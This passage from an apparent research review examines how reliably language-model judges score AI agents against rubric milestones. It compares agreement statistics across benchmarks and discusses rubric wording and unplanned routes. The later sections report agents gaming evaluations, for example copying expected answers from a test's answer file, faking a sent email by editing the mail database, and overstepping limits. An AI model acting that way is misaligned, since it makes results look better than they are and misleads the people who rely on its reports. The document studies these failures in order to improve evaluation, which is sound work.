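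Most of these verdicts are easy, though. Agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals and never attempted another 23.1%. That leaves about 11.5% that they attempted but didn't complete, where a judge is most likely to mistake effort for success. The judge got 5.9% of all subgoals wrong, but Wang and colleagues don't say where these errors fell. In the worst case, they all fell on the attempted but incomplete subgoals, and the judge got about half of those wrong.

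The judge also had to decide, for each step, whether the subgoal was feasible and whether the step made progress. Wang and colleagues scored these answers with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The best judge scored 61.9 on feasibility and 74.7 on progress, while the reviewers scored 91.6 and 94.1. The judge did much better at naming the subgoal a step was aimed at (97.0 against the reviewers' 98.4) and at spotting the step that completed it (94.3 against 97.6).

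The feasibility score is worse than it sounds. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible, so a judge that called every step feasible would score about 46. The best judge marked 5.1% of steps as infeasible, and its score implies that it recognised roughly a fifth of those that people had marked.

Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. A menu option may look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu, and a code edit that adds a function but also introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators and reviewers agreed well on both questions, with kappas of 0.847 and 0.869.

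A judge that mistakes an infeasible subgoal for a feasible one doesn't necessarily give false credit, since it can still mark the subgoal "not completed". But it will attribute failures to the agent that the environment caused. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their own benchmark scores by using human labels to determine which subgoals were feasible.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest, at six reasoning settings each. Sol's accuracy on the final status of subgoals rose from 83.8% with no reasoning to 92.9% at the medium setting and 94.1% at the highest.

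Model size mattered less once the models reasoned for long enough. At the highest reasoning setting, Terra reached 93.9% agreement and Luna, the smaller model, reached 91.2%. Letting a smaller model reason for longer is often cheaper. Luna at the highest setting cost $15 for the whole benchmark, while Terra at medium cost $99 and reached 89.6%.

The gains from more reasoning weren't steady. Terra did better with no reasoning (91.5%) than with a little (89.1%), and Luna did better at the low setting (88.5%) than at the high one (84.0%). Sol got worse at judging feasibility, with its macro-F1 falling from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 at the highest setting. The share of steps it marked as infeasible fell from 9.7% to 5.1%. Each setting had a single run, so small differences mean little.

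### One verdict per item against one per task

The *Odysseys* judge decides one rubric item at a time and has a kappa of 0.788 against human labels. Jang and colleagues also ran the judge from an earlier web benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. That judge reads the attempt and gives one verdict on the whole task, and its kappa was 0.508.

These two figures measure agreement on different decisions. A fairer comparison uses whole-task verdicts from both judges, with a task passing under the *Odysseys* judge only if every item passes. The *Odysseys* judge then does even better, with a kappa of 0.849. Splitting the task into items probably explains much of its advantage, although the two judges also use different prompts and receive different screenshots.

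The 0.849 is surprising if the judge's errors are assumed to be independent. The judge wrongly rejected 4% of reached items, so with independent errors it would reject about 22% of the attempts that reached all six items. It rejected only 3% of the true successes, so its false rejections must fall mostly in attempts that failed anyway.

The item-level figures probably rest on about 740 labels. Jang and colleagues write that they computed agreement over 1,225 items, which is the number for all 200 tasks, but also that people labelled 120 attempts, which would have about 730 items. The whole-task results support the smaller number. With 200 attempts, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.5%, but the published accuracies are 92.6% and 75.2%. These match 112 and 91 correct verdicts out of 121 attempts. The published precision, recall and kappa also fit 121 attempts, which would have about 740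 items.

All the labels come from runs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest in the benchmark. The published precision and recall imply that it reached about 75% of the items and that the judge wrongly credited about 19% of the ones it missed. This rate can't hold for every agent, because the same judge credited UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model, with only 10.0% of the items, so it can't have credited more than about 10% of the ones that agent missed. A strong agent's failures are probably closer to success, and so harder to catch, than those of a weak agent that often never gets to the right page.

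Jang and colleagues don't report how often two people agree with each other, so it's unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

### Windows that hide the evidence

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 office tasks in 17 Windows programs, with an average of five checkpoints per task. Language models drafted the checkpoints, and a later step replaced prescribed actions such as "click button X" with states such as "the target file is open". People then confirmed that each checkpoint was essential to the task, whatever route the agent took.

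Two annotators independently graded the attempts at 100 of these tasks, which had 518 checkpoints in total. The judge (Qwen3-VL-Plus) agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.867, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.818 to 0.909. The judge's scores for the share of checkpoints reached in each task correlated at 0.91 with the annotators' scores. For the verdict on the finished task, kappa was 0.827, but the interval is much wider, from 0.669 to 0.954, because there were only 100 verdicts. There is again no figure for agreement between the two annotators.

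According to Li and colleagues, most of the judge's errors came from what the screenshots showed or missed. The judge gave false credit when the agent's actions looked successful but another window covered the result, and false rejections when the agent reached the required state briefly and then minimised or switched the window. In the invoice task, an agent might export the PDF and immediately open the email program. If no screenshot shows the finished export, the judge might reject the PDF milestone even though the file exists. A stronger model would probably fix only some of these errors, because the screenshots lack the necessary evidence.

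### Judging coding trajectories is harder

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models as judges. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 rubric items in two domains:

- 1,615 items ask whether a research report meets a requirement, such as stating a particular fact. The judge sees the question and the finished report, which averages 7,100 tokens.
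- 843 items ask about the trajectory of a coding agent, which averages 49,400 tokens and can run to 180 turns.

Only the coding items resemble the milestone checks described so far, but many of them are rules the agent must follow as it works, such as reading a file before editing it, rather than results it must reach.

Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled every item. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest to settle the final labels. The table shows balanced accuracy against those labels, averaged over four item categories in each domain.

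| Who judged | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |

On research reports, the best model matches the human average of 94.5. On coding trajectories, the best model scores 89.4 against a human average of 90.5, but the two groups of people in that average scored far apart. GPT-5.4 does better than one group and clearly worse than the other. The scoring also favors people, because any item on which both groups agreed kept that label. If both groups made the same mistake, it was treated as the correct answer, and any model that got the item right was marked wrong.

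The drop from reports to trajectories is small for the best models but large for weaker ones such as Qwen3.5-27B, which falls by almost 16 points. Peng and colleagues point out that coding trajectories are about seven times as long as reports and full of failed attempts, backtracking and repairs. To check a rule about tool use, a judge may have to look at every tool call.

Small differences in the coding ranking are uncertain because only 145 of the 843 coding items are unmet, and half of each category's score depends on the unmet ones. The Planning category has about 90 items, so perhaps 16 are unmet, and changing the verdict on one of these would move a model's overall score by 0.8 points. Four such changes could account for the 2.9 points between GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Peng and colleagues ran the commercial models in April and May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

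### Two kinds of mistake

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the wrong verdicts of leading models. The first is partial satisfaction, where the judge accepts evidence for part of a requirement as evidence for all of it. In one case, a coding agent was supposed to put similar tests into a shared, parameterised form. GPT-5.4 passed the item because the agent had done this for some tests, although other repetitive tests remained.

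The second is requirement expansion, where the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the rubric. One research report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the item because the report never explicitly called the filters a necessary measure.

Partial satisfaction leads to false credit. In the invoice task, for example, a judge might pass the Folder milestone because the new folder exists, without counting the invoices in it. Requirement expansion leads to false rejection. The judge might fail the Explanation milestone because the message gives "the annual insurance payment" as the cause without stating the amount, even though nobody asked for the amount.

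Some errors fit neither pattern. One rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, on the grounds that the user's request was in English. The model applied a sensible general rule instead of the rubric's.

Leading models also make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. A model can be strict in one domain and lenient in another. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient and Claude was strict.

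This overlap is low, but the errors aren't independent. If the figure is the share of all items misjudged by either model that both misjudged, two independent judges that each err on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%. A panel of different models could therefore correct many of its members' mistakes, but on some items, most of the panel would still be wrong. Peng and colleagues didn't test such a panel.

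### Prompts, batches and votes

For six of the models, Peng and colleagues tried three common ways to improve a judge or make it cheaper. They used a fixed fifth of the benchmark, which includes only about 170 coding items. If unmet items are as common in this subset as in the full benchmark, about three unmet items concern Planning, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by about 4 points. So only large or consistent effects on coding are worth taking seriously.

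Neither a more flexible prompt nor a stricter one helped in general. The flexible prompt told the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning. The strict prompt told it to answer "yes" only if the output met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding, the flexible prompt lowered the scores of five of the six models by 2.5 to 8.1 points. The strict prompt raised the scores of the two weakest models by 8.5 and 11.8 points but lowered the score of the strongest, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2. On research reports, neither prompt changed any model's score by more than 4 points.

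A plausible explanation is that strict instructions correct weak judges, which are too lenient by default, but push well-balanced judges into requirement expansion. Peng and colleagues conclude only that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Either way, a prompt that improved one judge may harm another.

Batching several items in one call made little difference on research reports, with changes between −1.9 and +0.8 points at four items per call. On coding, it caused large losses for some models. At two items per call, the loss ranged from 1.9 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 20.0 for Kimi K2.6. At five, GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points.

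Losses of that size are too large to be noise, but poor judgment may not be the only cause. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full set of coding items, so a drop of 35 points would leave it below 50, the score expected from random guessing. Peng and colleagues gave random labels to any answer they couldn't parse, and such answers may be more common when a model has to return five verdicts in a fixed format.

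The *OSWorld-Pro* judge is also hard to reconcile with a general rule against batching, since it judges roughly nine subgoals in one call and nearly matches people. It uses a newer model and has to label every step of the attempt, which may keep it from skipping over evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their earlier version, which asked one question per call, so we don't know whether the single call made the judge less accurate. Anyone considering batching could find out by comparing both versions on their own trajectories.

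**Repeated votes.** A judge's answers vary from call to call, so another option is to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. If the model gets an item right with probability $p$ on each call, the majority of an odd number $k$ of independent calls is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Majority voting reduces occasional errors, but it makes errors more likely on items the judge usually gets wrong. If a single vote is correct with probability $p = 0.8$, the majority is correct 90% of the time with three votes and 94% with five. If $p = 0.3$, the majority is correct 22% of the time with three votes and 16% with five.

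The gains from extra votes were modest. On coding, five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6 by 3.0, and more votes added little. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B got worse on coding as votes increased, losing 3.6 points at nine votes. It was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding items, so extra votes could only hurt its results on those items. Three to five votes are reasonable for a judge whose answers are unstable, but they don't help a judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of milestone.

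### Why the figures can't be ranked

Several other projects checked their judges on smaller samples, and their results vary much more:

- For *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents that have to follow a user's preferences, people labelled the criteria of 100 attempts. The judge agreed with them on 95.7%.
- *iOSWorld* (2026), also about phone agents, reports 86% agreement on the criteria of 128 attempts, all by Claude Opus 4.6.
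- *JoyFrontBench* (2026) tests agents that build web interfaces. Its judge matched people on 83.5% of 726 criteria.
- In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, two people scored 72 rubric components. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.628, almost the same as their kappa with each other, 0.642.
- *OCTAVE* (2026) asks agents to build browser games. People who played the games counted 75.9% of 241 requirements as satisfied, and the judge passed only 46.9%.

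The *OCTAVE* judge rejected 81 of the 183 requirements that people counted as satisfied. It agreed with people on 61.8% of all requirements, less than the 75.9% that a judge would have reached by passing everything. Each game had only one human tester, so some of the disagreements may be the testers' mistakes.

The table puts all the studies side by side. For RuVerBench it gives the best model in each domain.

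| Study | Labelled items | Share reached, according to people | Judge against people | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *OSWorld-Pro* | 2,814 | 65% | 94.1% accuracy | 95.6% accuracy |
| Jang and colleagues, *Odysseys* | about 740 | about 75% | 92.3% accuracy, kappa 0.79 | – |
| Li and colleagues, *WindowsWorld* | 518 | – | kappa 0.87 | – |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | 1,615 | 39% | 94.7% balanced accuracy | 94.5% balanced accuracy |
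| Peng and colleagues, coding trajectories | 843 | 83% | 89.4% balanced accuracy | 90.5% balanced accuracy |
| *iPrefBench* | criteria of 100 attempts | – | 95.7% accuracy, kappa 0.89 | – |
| *iOSWorld* | criteria of 128 attempts | 67% | 86% accuracy, kappa 0.69 | – |
| *JoyFrontBench* | 726 | – | 83.5% accuracy | – |
| *EverydayBench* | 72 | – | kappa 0.63 | kappa 0.64 |
| *OCTAVE* | 241 | 76% | 61.8% accuracy, kappa 0.26 | – |

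The studies use different measures, and two of those measures change with the share of milestones reached, so the fourth column doesn't rank the judges. A judge with the error rates implied by *Odysseys* would recognise 96% of reached milestones and wrongly credit 19% of unreached ones. Its scores would depend on the agent as follows.

| Share of milestones reached | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
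|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 0.61 | 88.5% |
| 50% | 88.5% | 0.77 | 88.5% |
| 75% | 92% | 0.79 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.61 | 88.5% |

The same judge looks mediocre or excellent depending on the agent and the measure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a judge with a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and about zero on two others. Those two violations were so rare that a few disagreements brought kappa close to zero, even though the judge and people agreed on nearly every case. This effect is easy to overstate when the imbalance is milder. *iOSWorld* attributes its lower kappa partly to 67% of its criteria being satisfied, but with the same 86% agreement and an even split, kappa would be only about 0.72.

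Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it can't correct for differences in the items being judged. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original rubric items because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. If they had kept those items, and a judge with 92% accuracy on the rest had matched people on only half of them, its overall accuracy would have been about 89.5%. Wang and colleagues skipped every task whose goal wasn't fully clear, and the reviewers of *WindowsWorld* rejected ambiguous instructions and subjective criteria. Rubrics written in a hurry will have more unclear items, so agreement will probably be lower.

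How judges rank against each other also depends on which agent they are judging. Peng and colleagues ranked their 18 judges separately on the coding trajectories of four agents. The correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, so the best judge for one agent's attempts may not be the best for another's.

The human baseline is the most useful figure for comparison, because ambiguity and difficulty affect people too, including experts such as the bankers who labelled BankerVerifierBench. Only three of the studies in the table have a human baseline, and one of those has just 72 items. In these three studies, the best judges match the baseline or come within about 1.5 points of it.

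### What ordinary attempts leave untested

In the desktop and web studies, people labelled milestones by looking at the recorded attempt, much as the judge did. Agreement shows that the judge reads this evidence as people do, but both can be wrong. If an agent enters a total that is off by 40 euros and the screenshot shows a plausible number in the right cell, a person who doesn't add up the invoices will pass the Sum milestone. The judge will pass it too, and the study will count the judge's verdict as correct.

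The attempts also came from general-purpose models that were not trained on these judges' verdicts. Such agents mostly either reach a milestone or fail visibly. Training on a judge's verdicts reinforces whatever the judge credits, including milestones the agent didn't reach, so a kind of judging error that is rare in ordinary attempts can become common.

None of these studies reports how often agents took a route that the rubric's author hadn't foreseen, or how well the judge did on those attempts. *OSWorld-Pro* also fixes the order of subgoals, which removes one of the main ways valid routes differ. Suppose agents reach 66 of 100 milestones, and reach one in twenty of those 66 by an unforeseen route. A judge that rejected all of these but made no other mistakes would still agree with people on about 97% of milestones.

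## Do judges accept routes that nobody planned for?

A judge can accept a route that the rubric's author didn't anticipate, but only if the milestone's wording and the judge's instructions allow it. Suppose the rubric for the invoice task includes the item "opens the File menu and saves the sheet under a new name". If an agent saves the sheet with a keyboard shortcut instead, a judge that follows the rubric literally must return "not reached", which is the same mistake that a much cheaper exact check would make.

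Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents and worked with Microsoft on the Universal Verifier, used to define the correct path through a website step by step. It stopped because the paths were hard to maintain and matched less and less of what agents did. Switching to a judge doesn't help if the rubric still requires the same path.

### From steps to results

The table rewrites three items for the invoice task so that they describe results.

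| Item that describes a step | Item that describes a result | Another route that now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the File menu and saves the sheet under a new name | The file exists under the new name and contains the latest changes | A keyboard shortcut |
| Clicks "New Folder" and pastes the six invoices | The folder March holds copies of all six invoices, and the originals are still in Downloads | Two terminal commands |
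| Clicks "Attach", selects the PDF and presses "Send" | Dana has received a message with the PDF attached | A mail program run from the terminal |

Rubric items that describe results are longer than those that describe recorded steps, because a step implies some conditions. For example, copying and pasting the invoices leaves the originals in place. An item that describes only the result must include that condition, or an agent that moves the files will pass.

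*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists over-constraint as a defect, meaning that a criterion requires a particular tool, library or method when others would satisfy the request. In its example of a sound rubric, code that reads CSV files earns points for parsing them correctly, whichever library it uses.

### Telling the judge to ignore the named route

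Anyone who reuses an existing rubric can put the same idea into the judge's prompt. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that tests whether desktop agents notice and repair errors made earlier in a task. Even if an item names an application or a menu path, the judge should pass it when the agent reached the same end state another way, such as by calling an application's programming interface or generating a file with code. The trajectory must show that the agent reached that state, and a claim in the agent's final message doesn't count as evidence.

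Like MyPCBench's prompt, this one also tells the judge to fail any item whose result a later step undid. An agent is still allowed to copy the invoices into the wrong folder, notice, and move the copies to the right one.

This second rule needs care when a state only has to hold temporarily. In the ToolSandbox task, the agent turns on cellular service to send a text. If it turns the service off afterwards, a judge might decide that it undid the milestone. Wording the milestone as "The service was on when the agent sent the message" would avoid the problem.

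A judge also has to see evidence of the other route. Hu and colleagues treat the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs as the main evidence and screenshots as support, because strong agents often use the command line and leave few screenshots. They report that GPT 5.5 scored 85.0% on MyPCBench when judged this way, compared with an official score of 45.1%, and conclude that scoring from screenshots underestimates such agents.

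The direction is plausible, but the comparison can't show the size of the effect, because the 85.0% counts tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three runs. If each run succeeded independently with a probability of 45.1%, the agent would solve 83% of tasks at least once in three runs. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retries help less than that, but they could still account for much of the gap.

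Hu and colleagues also compared their judge with human graders on 80 tasks, again counting a task as solved if one of three runs passed every item. The human graders counted 20 tasks as solved. The judge rejected five of those, a quarter of the successes, and accepted none of the other 60 tasks.

Unplanned terminal routes can't explain most of these rejections, because four of the five concerned EvoCUA-32B, an agent that can only use the mouse and keyboard. The check left out GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are more likely to work from the command line, so it provides little evidence about whether the instruction works for command-line routes, where it matters most.

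### When the user chose the route

Sometimes the user asks for a particular route, and the guide to rubric quality exempts strictness that the user asked for from its rule against over-constraint. It is hard to tell such a request from an incidental detail.

In one case from CUA-Recovery, the user wanted five events in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar, with invitations to other people. The agent created them in the desktop's own calendar program. The shared calendar stayed empty and nobody received an invitation, so the agent missed the end state rather than reaching it by another route. The application's name specifies where the result has to be, whereas "File menu" only specifies how to get there.

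*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of two routes that seem to produce the same result. A user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent writes formulas, and another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. The sheets look identical until someone edits a monthly figure and only the formulas update. An item that requires "totals that update when the figures change" covers this difference without specifying which clicks the agent must make.

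Routes are harder to judge when the user names a booking site, such as when the user says Resy and the agent books the table on OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the platform unless they say otherwise. But their list of agent errors includes silently switching away from a specified platform.

These positions are compatible if Resy was unavailable and the agent reported the switch. If Resy was working, they conflict, because naming the site could already count as saying otherwise. For example, the user might have a voucher there.

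A rubric writer can settle this in advance by marking which applications the user asked for. The CUA-Recovery prompt doesn't make this distinction. It gives the judge the user's task only as context and lets the end state override any application that the item names. The judge could therefore accept a substitution that the user would have refused.

### How rigidity comes back

A rubric that describes only results can still reject valid routes if it asks for results that nobody requested. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria, and the ticket price and links in the Nashville rubric were examples. In another task, an agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta on Booking.com and then give the name and address of the closest coffee shop. An early rubric gave 6 of its 8 points for reporting the hotel's identity and rating, total price and street address. The agent reported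 only the coffee shop and got 2 of 8. The same attempt got 9 of 9 under a rubric that checked the search, the choice of hotel and the coffee shop.

The early rubric had turned intermediate findings into things the agent had to deliver. Even a good rubric doesn't prevent this, because a judge can add its own requirements when it reaches a verdict, as some judges did in RuVerBench.

The wording of milestones can make a judge penalize one mistake repeatedly. Suppose the PDF item reads "a PDF with the correct total exists" and the Email item reads "Dana has received a PDF with the correct total". The agent then fails three milestones for one addition error, and the score falls to 0.4 instead of 0.8. The Universal Verifier prevents this by scoring each item in light of what the agent knew at that step.

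*SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade written answers in law, recommends the same treatment of follow-on errors and gives alternative solutions their own paths in the marking scheme. This matters for agents because an unexpected first choice may not be an error. But examiners can only write paths for the alternatives they think of.

Overlapping items can also inflate a score. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the same figures earned credit separately in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. They merged the repeated items.

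The task "Buy organic blueberries, or non-organic if those are unavailable" has two valid endings, and an agent should reach only one. If the rubric lists both as ordinary milestones, every correct attempt loses credit for one. The Universal Verifier removes a conditional milestone when its condition isn't met.

In the task about the price of a window seat, the conditional item is worth 4 of 13 points. If no direct flight existed, an agent that checked and reported this would score 9 of 13 (69%) with the item counted, and 9 of 9 with it removed. Rosset and colleagues count 80% as a pass when they compare execution scores with people's, so the agent would pass only if the item were removed.

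Someone who writes a rubric after watching only one successful attempt may mistake its incidental choices for required milestones. The Universal Verifier avoids this by writing the rubric before looking at any attempts. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead use several attempts by different models to find faults in the rubric. When many attempts fail a criterion, their system re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the criterion is at fault, then rewrites unfair criteria and grades the attempts again.

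Researchers compared two ways of repairing rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, one based on a single attempt and the other on attempts from three model families. The first changed 30 rubrics and the second changed 29, but only 9 of these were the same. The varied attempts therefore exposed problems that a single attempt had missed. AI reviewers checked 19 of the 20 repairs that only the varied attempts had prompted, and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful.

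Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models made. Agreement among attempts is therefore weak evidence that a route is valid, especially if the models learned from similar data. But the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases, so relying on it isn't safe either.

*OSWorld-Pro* doesn't let the judge assign a step to an earlier subgoal. This rule suits only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the one before it, and one of the benchmark's own examples doesn't meet that condition. The agent has to build a financial workbook, then a written report, then a presentation. The presentation needs the chart from the workbook but nothing from the report. An agent that made the slides before the report would do valid work, but the judge would have no permitted label for many of its steps.

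The high agreement with people doesn't rule out this problem, because Wang and colleagues gave the annotators the same rule about order. If the rule misdescribes an attempt, a person and a judge who both follow it will agree on the wrong labels.

A graph of dependencies, like the one in ToolSandbox, is more flexible than a fixed list. In the invoice task, the sum has to come before the PDF and the PDF before the email, but the agent can copy the invoices at any point. If one message completes both Email and Explanation, there are four valid orders, and a fixed list accepts only one of them.

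### Separate scores for execution and outcome

Even a careful rubric will miss some valid routes, so it helps that the Universal Verifier scores execution against the rubric items and judges the outcome separately. The table shows how Rosset and colleagues' guidance treats four cases.

| What happened | Execution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall blocked the agent, which reported it and tried nothing else | Success | Failure |
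| The agent got past a block by using another source and delivered a correct result | Success | Success |
| The approach was right but the final answer was wrong | Loses points | Failure |
| The agent did the task but also put an unrequested item in the cart | Loses points | Failure |

In the second case, the agent takes an unplanned route and passes on both execution and outcome. If a rubric is too narrow for such a route, the execution score may be low even though the outcome verdict is a success. A person should then review the attempt, since either the rubric missed a valid route or the agent reached the result in a way it shouldn't have.

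The two scores can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 63.5% of GPT-5's attempts for execution and 39.9% for outcome. Averaging the scores would hide whether the agent worked badly or met obstacles.

Separate scores for execution and outcome don't settle what counts as good execution, though. Two people rating the same attempts agreed less on execution (kappa 0.36 to 0.45) than on outcome (0.53 to 0.57), and questions about routes mostly fall under execution.

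The outcome verdict is strict as well. In a set of 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier rejected about 32% of those that Microsoft's own annotators labelled as successes. Some of these rejections may have been right. On a second set of 106 attempts, annotators first judged without seeing the verifier's reasoning, then reconsidered after reading it. They changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, and the share of labelled successes that the verifier rejected fell from 62% to 35%. The annotators may have noticed real mistakes, or the verifier's confident explanation may have swayed them.

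Earlier versions of the verifier also rejected attempts for trivial reasons. One objection was that an agent had not proved its inference that people can take most Coursera courses for free. The developer added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. An AI agent that later refined the prompts added the more concrete question of whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, which corrected more than ten false rejections.

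### Routes that reach the result and still don't count

A judge that accepts every route to the right result is too flexible. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. The reports looked perfect and passed, but the agent had skipped the analysis and copied the expected answers word for word from the file that contained them.

A check that reads only the final files can't distinguish an agent that copied the answers from an honest one if both leave identical files. Making the check stricter doesn't help, because the copied reports match the expected answers exactly. Only the trajectory shows which agent analysed the data and which opened the answer file.

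Even with access to the trajectory, a judge needs to be told to look for such things. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' trajectories and found that a judge reading only the request and the final reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step. If the rubric covers only results, a judge with the full record may still largely ignore how the agent got there.

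CUA-Recovery lets agents read an application's underlying data, but reading an answer file is invalid. The data are part of the user's computer, and using them is one way of doing the job. The answer file exists only because someone is testing the agent, so an agent that depends on it will fail when a real user asks for a report that nobody has written yet.

If the worker's accountant had left a correct March total in the Documents folder, copying it would probably be fine, unless the worker wanted an independent check. The rubric should state which sources are off limits, and test builders should keep the answer file where the agent can't reach it.

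Shi and colleagues separate the question of whether an agent could game the rubric from whether it did. For the first, they recalculate results from the submitted work and use the reference only as a secondary check. For the second, they look for evidence in the trajectory, such as a command that opens the answer file, since a weak rubric doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

Other invalid routes only appear to reach the result. Suppose an agent edits the email program's database so that a message to Dana appears in the Sent folder. The screenshot is convincing, but Dana has received nothing. Generating files with code is a valid route to the Folder milestone because the files are the result, whereas an entry in the Sent folder is only evidence of the result.

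Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for missing files. If the original file is unavailable, retrieving the same file from another appropriate place makes the subgoal feasible, but creating a substitute doesn't.

### The experiment that is missing

A search found no experiment that directly measures how often judges reject a correct route because nobody planned for it. The closest result comes from coding. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a software project and write criteria for fixing a reported problem. The agent saw how many lines the reference fix changed, but not the fix itself, and was told to write criteria that any correct fix could satisfy. A judge then scored 7,291 proposed fixes whose test results were already known.

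Among the fixes that passed the tests, those resembling the reference fix still scored higher. The gap was widest for criteria about which files and functions to change, which come closest to specifying a route. Gerek and colleagues take this as a sign that their rubrics aren't fully neutral. But a fix can pass the tests without satisfying every requirement, so fixes that resemble the reference may also be better on average. Any bias could come from the criteria, the judge or both.

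RubricCraft offers more encouraging but narrower evidence. Its rubrics failed none of the 190 spreadsheets the benchmark's checker accepted, while simpler rubrics failed 2.6%. But these spreadsheets matched the reference in every cell the checker compares, so they don't test how a judge treats a valid result that looks different.

Existing stress tests mostly measure the opposite error, false acceptance. *BabelJudge* (2026) treats a reference trajectory as correct and damages copies of it in nine ways, for example by swapping in the wrong tool. A judge that rejected every unusual step could do well on such a test. To find false rejections, researchers would have to change the route and keep the result correct.

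For the Folder milestone, they could use four trajectories:

| Route | Copies in the folder | Correct verdict | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, as recorded | Six | Reached | Ordinary false rejection |
| Terminal | Six | Reached | False rejection on an unplanned route |
| Menu, as recorded | Five | Not reached | Ordinary false credit |
| Terminal | Five | Not reached | False credit on an unplanned route |

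The main result would be the difference between the false rejection rates in the first two rows. The last two rows are included because a judge that passes everything would have a false rejection rate of zero. A program could confirm the number of copies, and people could confirm that each attempt met the task's other conditions.

All four trajectories should end with the same kind of evidence, such as a listing of both folders. Otherwise the judge might reject the terminal route only because it left no screenshot. The trajectories could be synthetic. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, already mixes real trajectories with synthetic ones that assert the right answer without any tool calls. It scores both kinds with the same judge and milestones, without marking the synthetic ones.

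A study could judge each trajectory with step wording and with result wording, each with and without the CUA-Recovery instruction, to see whether changing the wording or adding the instruction helps more.

Researchers would have to create routes for the experiment, because ordinary attempts would yield too few unplanned ones. If a judge rejected 4% of reached milestones on planned routes and 12% on unplanned ones, researchers would need about 180 reached milestones of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in twenty reached milestones came by an unplanned route, collecting 180 from ordinary attempts would mean labelling 3,600, about twice as many as *OSWorld-Pro* contains.

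## Why do judges give credit for plausible but wrong paths?

Researchers have measured false credit far more often than the rejection of unplanned routes, but mostly in verdicts on whole tasks. Those verdicts are still relevant to milestones, because a judge that passes a failed task has missed at least one thing the agent didn't do.

### How lenient judges are

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each attempt separately, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

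The table shows the percentage of true successes that six of the judges accepted and the percentage of true failures that they caught. The false-credit rate is 100 minus the percentage of failures caught. The last two columns cover a subset of 284 hard attempts.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
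| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
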